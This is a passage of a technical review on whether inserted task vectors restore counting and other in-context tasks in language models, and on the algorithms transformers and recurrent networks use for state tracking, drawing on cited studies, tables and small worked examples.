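where h is the colon's activation in the zero-shot run, v is the task vector, and P keeps only the directions that distinguish one task from another. Everything outside those directions would stay as it was. Dai and Fan use the same operation to move answers between counting prompts. Applied to the rule, it would test whether the model can count when it keeps what it has collected about the query. The difficulty is in choosing P, because the directions that identify a task only partly overlap with those that restore it.

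### Does the vector carry the dummy query's count?

The counting tasks may also have failed to transfer because the dummy query has a count of its own, an explanation Li and colleagues do not discuss. If the dummy is "newt, plum, fig", the activation at the colon may already represent "two" when the researcher saves it. Inserting that activation into a new prompt would then tend to produce "two", whatever the new list contains.

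Some evidence suggests this is not true of vectors from the middle layers. Luo and colleagues translated the activation at the last colon into words at every layer of Idefics2, as if it were the model's final output. When the task was to name a capital, roughly the first half of the layers gave the colon, the next 40% gave words for the task, such as "headquarters", and the last 10% gave the name of a city. If counting works the same way, a vector from the middle layers would contain the task but not the answer.

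Dai and Fan tested this more directly on counting. They copied the whole activation at the final token from one counting prompt into another with a different count. When they did this in early layers, the models gave the source prompt's answer no more often than chance, but in the last layer, each of the six models gave it in all 20 of its trials. The change came late in most models, but in gpt-oss-120b the source prompt's answer transferred in more than half of the cases from layer 20 of 36 onward.

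Their experiment may also underestimate how much of a count an earlier activation can transfer. Both of their prompts asked the model to count, so after an early copy the later layers could recompute the correct answer from the item positions. A zero-shot prompt has no instructions to count, so a weak trace of the dummy's answer would face less competition from the correct one. The rest of the vector might even help by making all number words likely, so that a small remainder of the dummy's count could decide between "one" and "two". When Hendel and colleagues translated GPT-J's vector for naming capitals into words, the top results were mostly cities, such as London, Paris and Berlin.

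Choosing the layer by its restored accuracy, as Li and colleagues do, could make the problem worse. If no layer makes the model count, an early vector would have little effect, and the model would rarely answer with a number word. A late vector would make it repeat the dummy's answer, which would be right about a third of the time if the three counts are equally common, so the search would select the late layer. On a task that does transfer, a middle layer would score higher. The search is therefore most likely to choose a vector that carries the dummy's answer when the method has already failed for some other reason.

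However, this explanation does not easily explain why the position task transferred when the counting tasks did not. The position task also has three possible answers, and its dummy query also has an answer that the vector could carry. For the explanation to hold, either the dummy's count would have to appear in earlier layers than the dummy's position, or the model would have to fail at counting for a separate reason and repeat the dummy's answer only because of that failure.

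Suppose one word of the dummy is changed so that its count changes, for example from "newt, plum, fig" to "newt, plum, mole", while the solved examples, the layer and the test query stay the same. If the model's answer then changes from "two" to "one", the vector carries the dummy's count. Replacing "fig" with "lime" serves as a control because it changes the word but not the count. Over many queries, the measure is how often the output equals the dummy's count when that differs from the correct count. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) uses the same kind of score for long-context counting in Qwen and Gemma models. It copies the activation at the answer position from one prompt to another, layer by layer, and records how often the output matches the source prompt's count.

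Li and colleagues do not report whether the wrong answers match the dummy query's count. If they usually do, the low restored accuracy mostly reflects answers copied from the dummy query, and researchers would have to repeat the experiment at layers where the vector does not yet contain an answer. If the wrong answers are unrelated to the dummy query, copying cannot explain the failure. In that case, the vector may lack the procedure, the rule may reach the colon too late, or inserting the vector may erase information the model needs for counting.

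## What a single inserted vector can and cannot carry

Inserting a single vector also fails on some tasks that involve no state. If these failures have a common cause, it might explain the failures on counting tasks too, without reference to state tracking. One possible cause comes from a theory about what a task vector contains.

### A task vector as one blended example

Dong, Jiang and colleagues conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that an inserted task vector acts like a single solved example, which the model has made by blending all the examples in the few-shot prompt. They derive this for a transformer much simpler than a language model. It has no MLPs and uses linear attention, which weights other positions by products of vectors, without the softmax step that makes ordinary attention weights positive and sum to one.

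In this setting, a task is a matrix W and the answer to a query x is y = Wx. The prompt contains n example pairs (x_i, y_i), from which the network has to work out the answer to a new query. Earlier research had shown that a trained linear-attention layer does this with a step of gradient descent, meaning that it adjusts an estimate of W in the direction that most reduces the error on the examples. If the estimate starts at zero, the first step gives

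W' = η(y_1 x_1^T + ... + y_n x_n^T) = ηYX^T,

where η is the step size, and the columns of X and Y are the inputs and answers of the examples. Each term y_i x_i^T is a matrix of rank one, so it sends every query to some multiple of the same vector, y_i. A sum of several such terms can have a higher rank and give answers in several directions.

Dong and colleagues then place a separate token between each input and its answer, like the arrow in "hot → cold". In networks trained on such prompts, the first layer writes a weighted sum of the examples at each arrow. With the weights β = (β_1, ..., β_n), this sum contains the pair

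Xβ = β_1 x_1 + ... + β_n x_n and Yβ = β_1 y_1 + ... + β_n y_n.

If a researcher copies this activation into a prompt without examples, the later layers treat it as the only example. The gradient step is then

W' = η(Yβ)(Xβ)^T,

which has rank one however many examples went into the blend. The output for a query x is η(Xβ · x)Yβ. The query affects the size and sign of the output, but the output always lies along Yβ. Further gradient steps on the same example don't help, because each adds only another multiple of (Yβ)(Xβ)^T.

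### A swap that one blended example cannot teach

Suppose the task maps (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (1, 0). If the prompt contains both examples and η = 1, the gradient step gives the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which performs this mapping exactly.

Blending the two examples with a weight of 1/2 each makes Xβ and Yβ both (1/2, 1/2), so every entry of W' is 1/4 and the output is (1/4, 1/4) for either query. This output is equally close to both answers. Other weights don't solve the problem. If β = (b_1, b_2), the outputs for the two queries are b_1(b_2, b_1) and b_2(b_2, b_1), which lie on the same line, while the correct answers are at right angles to each other.

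More generally, a rank-one matrix can swap x and y only if y = x or y = -x. All its outputs are multiples of the same vector, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the matrix twice then multiplies x by c², which must equal 1 for x to return to itself.

### Bijection tasks in a language model

To test this on a real model, LLaMA 7B, Dong and colleagues combined each task with its inverse and put ten examples in each prompt. In one of these bijection tasks, the model has to capitalise lowercase letters and lowercase capital ones. The table gives the results for five of the eight combined tasks, as well as for copying and antonyms, which are their own inverses.

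| Task | Vector, one direction | Vector, reverse direction | Examples, both directions mixed | Vector, both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and capitals | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Present and past tense | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
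| Copying a letter | | | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonyms | | | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The vectors worked well in each direction separately, but when the directions were mixed, restored accuracy fell to between 0.33 and 0.55 across all eight combined tasks. In the task with capitals, the model could still produce the right letter but could not tell upper case from lower case, much like the network in the swap example. Copying and antonyms did far better, and Dong and colleagues match them to the two exceptions, y = x and y = -x.

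The results for letters, "-ing" forms and plurals are the clearest, because the model did well on them when it was given examples. The past-tense results are weaker evidence about task vectors, because the model had trouble with the task itself. Even with ten examples, it reached only 0.52 on the mixed task.

### Whether the theory carries over to counting

Taken literally, the theory predicts too many failures. A rank-one matrix can only produce outputs along one line, so it could not capitalise 26 different letters or name the capitals of different countries. It could not even copy 26 letters, because the exception for copying covers only one pair of vectors at a time. Yet inserted vectors restore a language model's ability to do all of these tasks. The model can look up the capital of France in its own weights, which the linear network cannot do.

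The bijection results therefore have a possible explanation that is simpler than one based on matrix rank. An inserted vector may select one mapping that the model has already learned, but a mixed task requires choosing between two mappings depending on the query. That would produce the same failures.

The claim that models blend their examples has better evidence. Dong and colleagues measured how strongly each attention link in a language model influenced its prediction. Just before the layer where inserting the vector worked best, the last arrow in the prompt drew on the answers of all the examples. When they changed one example at a time, later examples affected the vector more than earlier ones, as their theory predicts for causal attention.

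It is harder to say whether the blend then acts like one example. In LLaMA 13B, an inserted vector gave 85% accuracy on grammatical tasks such as forming plurals, compared with 56% for one real example in the prompt. The figures were 74% and 58% for translation, and about equal for factual knowledge, at 69% and 70%. The vector can therefore outperform one ordinary example, but this doesn't refute the conjecture, because a blend of ten examples might be clearer than one chosen at random.

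The 33 tasks in these experiments do not include counting, but the rank-one limit gives no reason to expect counting to fail. A list of three words, each a fruit or an animal, can be described by (f_1, f_2, f_3), where f_i is 1 if word i is a fruit and 0 if it is an animal. The number of fruits is f_1 + f_2 + f_3. A rank-one matrix can compute this sum and represent it as a distance along a single direction, with "two" twice as far along as "one".

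If each number word needs its own direction, no matrix of any rank can do the task. The lists (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both have the answer "one", so a matrix would have to map their sum, (1, 1, 0), to twice the vector for "one" rather than to a separate vector for "two". The linear network would therefore fail even if given every example.

The position task, finding the fruit, transferred in Gemma. But if "first", "second" and "third" have separate directions, this task requires a matrix of rank three, which one blended example cannot provide. Under that assumption, the rank-one limit would rule out a task that worked, and it doesn't explain why counting in particular failed.

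The bijection failures are also milder than the counting failures by Li and colleagues' standard. On the eight combined tasks, the vector recovered between 51% and 67% of the model's accuracy with examples, so none of these tasks would count as hard to transfer. The comparison is rough because the models and the chances of guessing correctly differ.

Another part of the theory may be more relevant. If the vector contains Yβ, it contains a blend of the example answers. Dong and colleagues use this blend to explain why translating a task vector directly into words often gives possible answers to the task. In a counting prompt, the blend would favour the number words in the most recent examples, and the patched model might repeat them regardless of what the new list contains. Changing the counts in the last few examples while keeping the rule and the dummy query the same would test this.

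### Which kinds of task transfer

The tasks so far have short answers that are easy to grade. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, tested a much wider range. They took instructions from Alpaca, a public set of instructions with example answers, and had two Qwen models generate at least 30 input-output pairs for each. This gave 3,096 tasks, such as rewriting a sentence, classifying a topic or finding the parts of speech. Many have no single correct answer, so another language model scored each response from 0 to 10 for correctness and, separately, for whether it was the right kind of answer.

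The experiments used Llama 3 8B with seven examples in each prompt. On a random sample of 1,000 tasks, vectors worked best when inserted at layer 15, but correctness still averaged slightly under 3 out of 10. Scores clearly improved around this layer for tasks that began with "convert" or "classify", but were about the same at every layer for tasks that began with "edit" or "describe".

With the vector inserted, the model often gave the right kind of answer but not the correct one. It consistently scored higher on format than on correctness. In a counting task, for example, the model would answer with a number word, but often the wrong one.

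The examples suggest that inserting a single vector is less likely to work when a task requires a separate judgement about every item. With an inserted vector, the model could classify "World Cup football results" as sports and turn "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water". When it had to categorise "Banana, Pen, Shark", it only repeated the three words in various orders, although it labelled each one correctly when given examples in the prompt. It also failed to label the parts of speech in a sentence. Counting also requires a judgement about every item, but it needs a running value as well, which neither of these tasks does. These examples are only illustrations, and Tikhonov and colleagues do not test how often tasks of this form fail.

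### Answers with several parts

Tikhonov and colleagues suspected that a language model forms a separate vector for each part of a complex task rather than a single vector for the whole. To test this, they had the model extract the colour, city and model name from descriptions of cars and write them in JSON, a standard format for labelled data. Each answer therefore alternated between fixed labels, such as "city", and values that depended on the description, such as "Sydney".

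One experiment compared two kinds of insertion at layer 15. The first inserted the usual task vector at the arrow before the answer. The second inserted a vector immediately before each label or value, with each vector taken from the matching punctuation mark in the last solved example. The table shows the average probability of the correct next token across 100 descriptions.

| Token to predict | No insertion | Vector at the arrow | Vector from the matching token |
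|---|---|---|---|
| Label "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Label "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Label "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The model name | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The vector at the arrow had almost no effect on any of these tokens, but the matching vectors affected them without carrying over the old answers. When the car in the solved example was green and the new one was red, the vector taken before "green" made the model write "red". Such a vector seems to make the model give the colour at this point, which the model finds in the new description.

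The comparison favours the matching vectors in one respect, because each one enters right before the measured token, while the arrow comes several tokens earlier. The experiment shows that the vector at the arrow does not carry the whole task, but a different one there might. The experiment also covers only one model and one output format.

Li and colleagues found a similar limit in Gemma 3 and Qwen3. In their mixed tasks, the model applies a different rule to each word in a list. For example, "upper, Greece, artists" requires an antonym, a capital and a French translation, so the answer is "lower, Athens, artistes". The researchers inserted a vector from the last colon and graded each part of the answer separately. They used only queries for which the model got every part right when given eight examples. The vector often restored the first part but not the later ones.

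The same kind of insertion did support the whole of a long answer on some tasks that repeat one rule, such as giving three antonyms, or that rearrange a list. The vector may cover the whole task when its parts belong together. Alternatively, the model's first answer may help with the rest. Once the model has turned "fall" into "rise", its own text contains a solved example of an antonym, so the later answers may succeed even if the vector carries only the first step. In the mixed task, by contrast, "lower" gives no hint that the next word should be a capital.

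To locate the later rules, Li and colleagues inserted vectors at the comma before a later part of the answer. They used the activation at either the matching comma in an eight-example prompt or the last colon. The table shows restored accuracy for the part directly after the comma, averaged over the mixed tasks.

| Model | Vector from the matching comma | Vector from the colon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.455 | 0.004 |
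| Gemma 3 12B | 0.295 | 0.004 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.413 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.198 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.293 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.248 | 0.004 |

The rule for the next part is therefore available at the comma in a form the model can use. Its effect is brief, since accuracy on later parts stayed below 0.02. Restored accuracy at the comma was still lower than for the same tasks on their own. Li and colleagues suggest that the full representation of a later subtask may be spread over the colon and the commas.

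The colon may still contain some information about what comes later. In the largest Gemma model, the vectors for antonyms alone and for antonyms as the first of several subtasks formed separate clusters, even though both lead to the same first answer. But the clusters could also differ because the mixed prompts contain words from the other subtasks.

Counting has a one-word answer, so these results do not directly explain why it fails. But they suggest that a model forms a usable representation of a step only shortly before needing it. If the model judges whether each word is a fruit at that word and only adds up the results at the colon, the vector from the colon would lack the first step, just as it lacks the later subtasks in a mixed task.

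### More vectors, or better ones

To insert more than one vector, Dong and colleagues replaced the activation at every arrow instead of only the last, in prompts that already contained some real examples. In LLaMA 13B with four examples in the prompt, accuracy on bijection tasks was 67.2% without insertion, 70.4% with one vector and 72.5% with a vector at each arrow. The extra vectors added only about two points, and they cannot help on a zero-shot prompt, which has only one arrow.

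Better vectors make much more difference. Yang and colleagues train a vector by adding it to the activation and adjusting it by gradient descent until the model gives the right answers, while keeping the model's weights fixed. They compared these trained vectors with extracted ones in Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets, including capitals, antonyms and judging whether a film review is positive. With eight examples in the prompt instead of a vector, the model's average accuracy was slightly under 80%.

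| Where the vectors go | Extracted task vector | Function vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, one middle layer | 38% | 37% | 83% |
| Fourth token, same layer | 2% | 3% | 78% |
| Last five tokens, same layer | 18% | 32% | 86% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19% | 6% | 82% |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18% | 0% | 51% |

At the last token in the middle layer, the trained vector more than doubled the accuracy of the extracted one. Both were inserted at the same position and layer, so neither the capacity of a single activation nor the model's ability to use an inserted vector explains the extracted vector's low score. Using more positions or layers improved accuracy little and sometimes reduced it. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) reports a similar result for models that process both images and text, where two trained vectors did as well as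 three or seven.

A single activation can also hold much more than a simple rule. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (Ardoin, Einsele et al., 2026) compresses written instructions into one vector by taking a weighted sum of the activations at all the instruction's tokens, with weights chosen by a small trained network. On eight kinds of task, Llama 3.1 8B reached 85.4% accuracy with the vector and 86.9% with the full instruction. On three kinds of task that the small network had not seen in training, accuracy was 63.0% with the vector and 95.0% with the full instruction. In a preliminary test on the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, one vector held nine kinds of task at once without a clear loss of accuracy.

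Ardoin and colleagues insert their vector in an early layer, at a placeholder token before the query. The words of the query can therefore attend to the vector, which they would have to do if the model needs the rule at each item in order to count. But the study's tasks mostly involve retrieving facts, and the researchers say they have not shown that the method works for tasks that need reasoning.

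Another approach lets the vector depend on the query. *Where and What Matters* (2025) argues that averaging many examples into one fixed vector loses details of the task, and proposes a method that selects both the vectors and where to insert them. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) measures how much a fixed vector loses. It calculates the inserted vector from the query's activation with a linear formula, which gave 75.2% accuracy, compared with 55.7% for the best constant vector it could fit.

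This would probably improve results on bijection tasks, because the vector could differ for lowercase and capital letters. Success on counting would be harder to interpret, because the formula, like a linear probe, might add up the item facts itself and supply the model with the count.

Li and colleagues suggest that methods that intervene at several layers may be better at restoring tasks with intermediate states. They mention *Implicit In-Context Learning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) and *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Hu and colleagues, 2025), but did not test either method on their counting tasks. None of Dong and colleagues' 33 tasks, Yang and colleagues' seven datasets or Ardoin and colleagues' eleven instruction tasks involves counting or tracking an object. The closest is adding tuples of numbers, one of the three unfamiliar tasks that Ardoin and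 colleagues tested.

Researchers could improve the test of inserting a counting vector before the items by training one vector for the colon after "Q" and another for the last colon, instead of moving a vector from one colon to the other. If the vector at the last colon made the model count correctly on lists of new words, the problem in Gemma would be with the extracted vector. If only the earlier one worked, the model probably needs the rule while it reads the items. Training can find vectors that the model never forms by itself, so success would show what a vector can make the model do, but not how the model counts when it has examples in its prompt.

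## Algorithms a transformer can use to track state

Li, Campbell and colleagues suggest that even simple counting may rely on computation spread over several tokens and layers. Whether the computation must be spread out this way depends on the algorithm the model uses. The best evidence comes from permutation composition, a task in which a model reads a series of rearrangements of some objects and must give their final order. Li, Guo and Andreas studied this task because many other state-tracking problems, such as evaluating a Boolean expression, can be converted into rearrangements of five or more objects.

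### Four rearrangements, composed in two ways

Suppose that A, B and C stand in a row and four rearrangements follow:

- a_1: swap the left and middle objects;
- a_2: swap the middle and right objects;
- a_3: move the left object to the right end, so that the other two shift one place left;
- a_4: swap the left and middle objects.

The obvious method is to apply them one at a time.

| After | Order |
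|---|---|
| Start | A B C |
| a_1 | B A C |
| a_2 | B C A |
| a_3 | C A B |
| a_4 | A C B |

The other method first combines a_1 with a_2 and a_3 with a_4. The first pair moves the left object to the right end, and the second pair swaps the left and right objects, whatever order the objects are in. Applying the first pair and then the second turns A B C into B C A and then into A C B, the same result as before.

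The second method works because composition is associative:

((a_1 a_2) a_3) a_4 = (a_1 a_2)(a_3 a_4).

A model can group the factors in any way as long as it keeps their order. The product a_3 a_4 describes a change that applies to any earlier arrangement of the objects, so a model can compute it without knowing the result of a_1 and a_2. The product is not a state, because it doesn't give the position of any object.

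Position 4 can use the state computed at position 3 only in a layer above the one that produced it. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains that each update of this kind pushes the state deeper into the network until the model runs out of layers. Applying 100 rearrangements one at a time would take about 100 layers. Combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on takes only seven layers, because seven rounds of pairing can combine up to 2^7 = 128 rearrangements.

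### Four candidate algorithms

Li, Guo and Andreas describe four algorithms that a transformer could use for this task.

In the sequential algorithm, each layer computes the state at one more position. After layer 1, position 2 holds the order after two rearrangements, and after layer 2, position 3 holds the order after three.

The parallel algorithm needs a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. It exists for three objects because of how their swaps and rotations combine. Every rearrangement of three objects is a swap, a rotation of all three to the left or right, or no change. A swap followed by a rotation has the same effect as the opposite rotation followed by the same swap. This makes it possible to move all the swaps to one end, reversing each rotation they pass, and then only count swaps and rotations.

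In the associative algorithm, a position holds the product of the last 2^l rearrangements after layer l:

a_(t-2^l+1) ... a_t.

In layer l, position t combines its own product with the one that position t - 2^(l-1) held after the previous layer. If there are fewer than 2^l rearrangements up to position t, it holds the product of all of them. In the example, the positions hold the following products.

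| Position | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a_1 | a_1 | a_1 |
| 2 | a_2 | a_1 a_2 | a_1 a_2 |
| 3 | a_3 | a_2 a_3 | a_1 a_2 a_3 |
| 4 | a_4 | a_3 a_4 | a_1 a_2 a_3 a_4 |

The parity-associative algorithm first uses parity to rule out half of the possible orders. A rearrangement's parity is whether it is equivalent to an odd or an even number of swaps. The final order is odd if an odd number of the rearrangements are odd, and even otherwise. In the example, a_1, a_2 and a_4 are odd, so the final order must be odd, which narrows the six possible orders to A C B, B A C and C B A. A model can work out the parity in its early layers, since this only requires counting, and then use the associative method to decide among the remaining orders.

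### What probing and patching should show

A probe that reads the current order at each position should give different results under the four algorithms. Under the sequential algorithm, it should succeed at about one more position with each layer, or 5% of a 100-item sequence after five layers. Under the associative algorithm, the number of positions where it succeeds should double with each layer, reaching 32% of the sequence after five layers and all of it after seven. Under the parallel algorithm, it should succeed everywhere after a fixed number of layers. Under the parity-associative algorithm, its results should show the same doubling, but a second probe should be able to read the parity everywhere from an early layer.

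In their patching experiments, Li, Guo and Andreas changed the first rearrangement in a sequence. They ran the model on the altered sequence and, at one layer, restored the original activations at every position up to t. They checked whether the model gave the original answer.

The table above shows what the associative algorithm predicts for a sequence of length four. Before layer 1, only position 1 contains information about a_1, so restoring that position is enough. After layer 1, position 4 still lacks the product from position 2, so the restored stretch must reach position 2. After layer 2, position 4 contains the full product, so restoring positions 1 to 3 has no effect. The necessary stretch doubles with each layer. Under the sequential algorithm it would grow by one position per layer, and under the parallel algorithm it would jump from the first position to the last.

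If the original and altered answers have the same parity, the parity-associative algorithm predicts that the necessary stretch doubles as before. If their parities differ, restoring earlier positions in the middle layers should only partly repair the answer, because the last position already contains the wrong parity.

### What the trained models do

Li, Guo and Andreas trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the objects' order after every rearrangement. Some models had been pretrained on ordinary text, and others started from random weights.

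The models consistently learned the associative or the parity-associative algorithm, and probing and patching always identified the same one. None showed the pattern of the sequential or the parallel algorithm. In parity-associative models with three objects, a probe at around the second layer gave the correct order a probability of about one third, as expected if the activation contained only the parity of the order.

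The attention weights support the same division. One head in a parity-associative model attended more to odd rearrangements than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In the associative models, no head did so at more than 6% of the lengths. Attention in those models instead formed a rough tree, with later layers connecting positions further apart.

Which algorithm a model learns depends partly on chance. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, and changing only the order of the training data could change which one a model learned. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained and the parity-associative one if they had not. Models using either algorithm stayed accurate up to about the length of their training sequences and then got much worse, although those using the associative algorithm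 were generally more accurate on longer sequences.

The results are limited evidence about step-by-step tracking, because most of the experiments used a Pythia model with twelve layers, which cannot carry out 100 updates at one per layer. Training on sequences this long therefore ruled out a purely sequential solution. A model that only had to follow five updates might well learn one. The absence of the parallel algorithm is more informative for three objects, because a solution with a fixed number of layers exists in that case.

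Li, Guo and Andreas also note that the predicted patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence for an algorithm, so the real mechanism may be more complicated. They leave open whether language models use the same mechanisms for situations described in ordinary text. Their models had to report the order at every position, which encourages them to compute the state at each one. A pretrained model that answers one question about where an object is doesn't have to report the state at every position.

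### How much depth the task needs

Computer scientists describe the limits of transformers in terms of circuits. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of any length, using gates that check whether at least a given number of their inputs are on. The class NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve if the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length. In both classes, the number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

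Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and most researchers believe that NC1 contains further problems, though nobody has proved it. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a transformer with a fixed number of layers has to answer directly, it can solve only problems in TC0. Composing rearrangements of five objects is one of the hardest problems in NC1, so if the two classes differ, no such transformer can do it for sequences of every length. With three objects the problem is in TC0, so this limit does not apply.

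The limit applies to a single model handling sequences of unlimited length, so it doesn't stop a transformer from handling sequences of 100 rearrangements. With the associative algorithm, ten layers would be enough for 1,024 rearrangements, and each further layer would double the length. Mozer and colleagues add that such proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

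A transformer with enough layers to work out a state can still fail to use it later if the state forms too deep in the network. Mozer and colleagues give the example of a man who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In a 2025 test, Gemini 2.5 Flash first took this to be a river bank, then said that he would probably find a cash machine there. Based on earlier experiments with Gemma 2 9B, they attribute this to the river meaning forming only in the deeper layers at "bank". The early layers at later words can't use it and may fall back on the more common financial meaning. Newer models make this mistake much less often, but information in their deeper layers still can't pass directly to earlier layers at later tokens. A model can get around this by writing a result out as text, which it then processes from the first layer onwards.

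### Why counting is different

Because the order of the updates doesn't matter for a count, a model can collect all the items at once with attention. A head that gives equal weight to each of n items can represent k fruits as

k/n.

To recover k, the model also needs n, because one fruit out of two and 50 out of 100 both give 0.5. Even with n, neighbouring counts become harder to separate as the list gets longer, because their fractions are 1/3 apart in a list of three but only 1/1000 apart in a list of 1,000.

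Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, worked out what this costs in a very small model. It has one attention head and no MLP, and it has to count the spaces in a text. A marker at the end of the text attends to every symbol, including itself. If the text contains only spaces, the output lies on the line between the vector for the marker and the vector for a space, at a distance along it of

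k/(k + γ),

where γ is the weight on the marker relative to one space. The steps between counts shrink as k grows. With γ = 10, going from one space to two moves the output by 0.076, but going from 50 to 51 moves it by only 0.003.

A linear formula can recover the count only if the steps are nearly equal. A very large γ makes them so, because the output is then close to k/γ, but it also makes every step tiny. For the rounded result to be correct for every count up to L, γ must grow in proportion to L², and the formula must multiply the output by a similar factor. In the model Shaffy and colleagues analyse, the length of some vectors must therefore grow in proportion to L.

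Real transformers also use layer normalisation, which rescales an activation to a fixed length. The count survives as an angle, because each space still changes the activation's direction. With a learned scaling after the normalisation, the necessary vector length grows only as L^(3/4). If the spaces contribute a tenth as much as the marker, they increase softmax's denominator by 10%. The same contribution at a right angle to the marker's makes the activation only 0.5% longer, so layer normalisation distorts the count much less than softmax does.

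Language models choose a number from a list of possible tokens rather than calculating it with one linear formula. Shaffy and colleagues show that using a separate output vector for each count keeps the vector lengths from growing, but in their constructions the gap between the scores for the right number and the next best one still shrinks. These results show which weights could work, but training may not find them.

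A large vocabulary can also make counting harder. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studied how a transformer could count earlier copies of the last token in its input. If an activation has at least as many dimensions as there are different tokens, each token can have its own direction, and averaging over the input gives a histogram of every token's share. With more tokens than dimensions, the directions overlap and the counts interfere with each other. If there are at least twice as many tokens as dimensions, the error on some inputs of length n grows in proportion to the square root of n.

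The model can avoid this by attending only to copies of the last token. But if there are k copies, each gets a weight of 1/k, and the MLP has to convert 1/k back into k. The weights get closer together as k grows. They are 0.5 and 0.33 for two and three copies, but 0.0100 and 0.0099 for 100 and 101. Yehudai and colleagues prove that an MLP with one hidden layer needs a width that grows in proportion to the input length to separate such values.

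None of this makes it difficult to count the fruits in a list of three words. The possible counts are far apart, and one layer of averaging is enough once the model has identified the fruits. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect that a model that receives the rule at the last colon would be unable to count.

Averaging also makes running counts harder to interpret. If a probe finds one, two and three at successive fruits, that doesn't show whether the model is averaging or adding one at each fruit. Every position could average over the items up to that point in the same layer, without receiving a count from the previous position. A counter that adds one to the previous position's count needs another layer at each step, as Shaffy and colleagues note.

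### Four levels of state tracking

Counting and permutation composition are only two kinds of state-tracking problem. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* divides problems with a finite number of states into four levels, each of which includes the ones before it.

| Level | Example in a program | What determines the final value |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | `let x = 4` | the only assignment to x |
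| Aperiodic | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | the latest assignment to x |
| Soluble | `x = x + 5` | all increments since x last received a new value |
| General finite | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | all swaps and assignments, in order |

At the first level, a state never returns to a value it has left. At the second, it can return, but repeating the same update eventually stops changing the state. The third level includes updates that cycle, such as adding 5 to a number that wraps around to zero after reaching a maximum. It also includes rearranging three objects, but rearranging five belongs to the fourth level.

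The number of fruits in a three-word list belongs to the first level, because it can only rise, from zero to at most three. So if state tracking explains why the counting vectors failed in Gemma, the difficulty of computing the state is unlikely to be the reason. A more plausible reason is where and when the model computes it.

The paper also introduces StateBench, a set of problems with between 8 and 64,000 assignments to up to 16 variables. Each problem originally contains swaps, and replacing them with increments or fixed values produces easier versions. All versions of a problem have the same number of variables and the updates in the same places, so differences in accuracy between difficulty levels are not due to length.

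In the first experiment, the researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on problems with up to 256 assignments. At these lengths, the transformers learned the first two levels but did not fully learn the fourth. On longer problems, transformers without position information lost accuracy immediately, while those with a common position encoding stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length. Models built from Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer, stayed accurate on the first three levels up to 64,000 assignments. They also learned the fourth level at the training lengths but did not fully generalize to longer problems.

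Pretrained models did worse. The 7-billion-parameter transformer Olmo 3 and a version that also uses recurrent layers did well on the first level, reached only about 90% on the second, and were at chance on the fourth at every length. These are the best results over six ways of writing the problem, so unfamiliar wording is unlikely to fully explain the errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models did well on the first two levels, but on the other two their accuracy fell to chance for inputs between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens long.

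The higher levels are harder partly because more of the updates matter. The researchers measured how often changing a variable in the middle of a problem could change the final answer. It could at a median of 8% of steps on the first two levels, where a later assignment often makes earlier ones irrelevant, and at about 75% on the others. Real Python functions fell into both groups, with many near each extreme.

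In theory, transformers can do better than these results suggest. An idealised transformer, which splits its attention exactly equally among the best matches and has numerical precision that grows with input length, can solve every problem on the third level. In the proof, the transformer uses averaging to count how often each kind of update occurs, then uses further layers to find the remainder. Training does not seem to produce anything as reliable.

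### Carrying the past or reading it again

A recurrent network carries a state from one token to the next within the same layer, so an update does not have to use up another layer. The state has a fixed size, however long the text is. In Gated DeltaNet it is a matrix S. If we leave out the parts that make old information fade and write new information, the update is

S_t = (I - βkk^T) S_(t-1),

where the network chooses the vector k and the number β at each token.

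Merrill and colleagues show why the range of β matters. Let k = (1, -1)/√2 and suppose the state contains two values, x and y. With β = 1, the update replaces both values with their average, (x + y)/2, so the network can no longer tell them apart. With β = 2, it swaps x and y. In theory, networks of this kind can solve every problem in the four-level hierarchy if β can go up to 2.

The disadvantage of a recurrent network is that it must select what to keep before it receives the question. A list of a million random bits won't fit into a small state, so the network can't reliably retrieve an arbitrary bit later. A transformer can, because it keeps activations for the whole text and can attend to the relevant ones. In the configurations that Merrill and colleagues compare, a full attention layer stores 512 MiB for a text of about 32,000 tokens, while a recurrent layer stores about 1 MiB for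 a text of any length.

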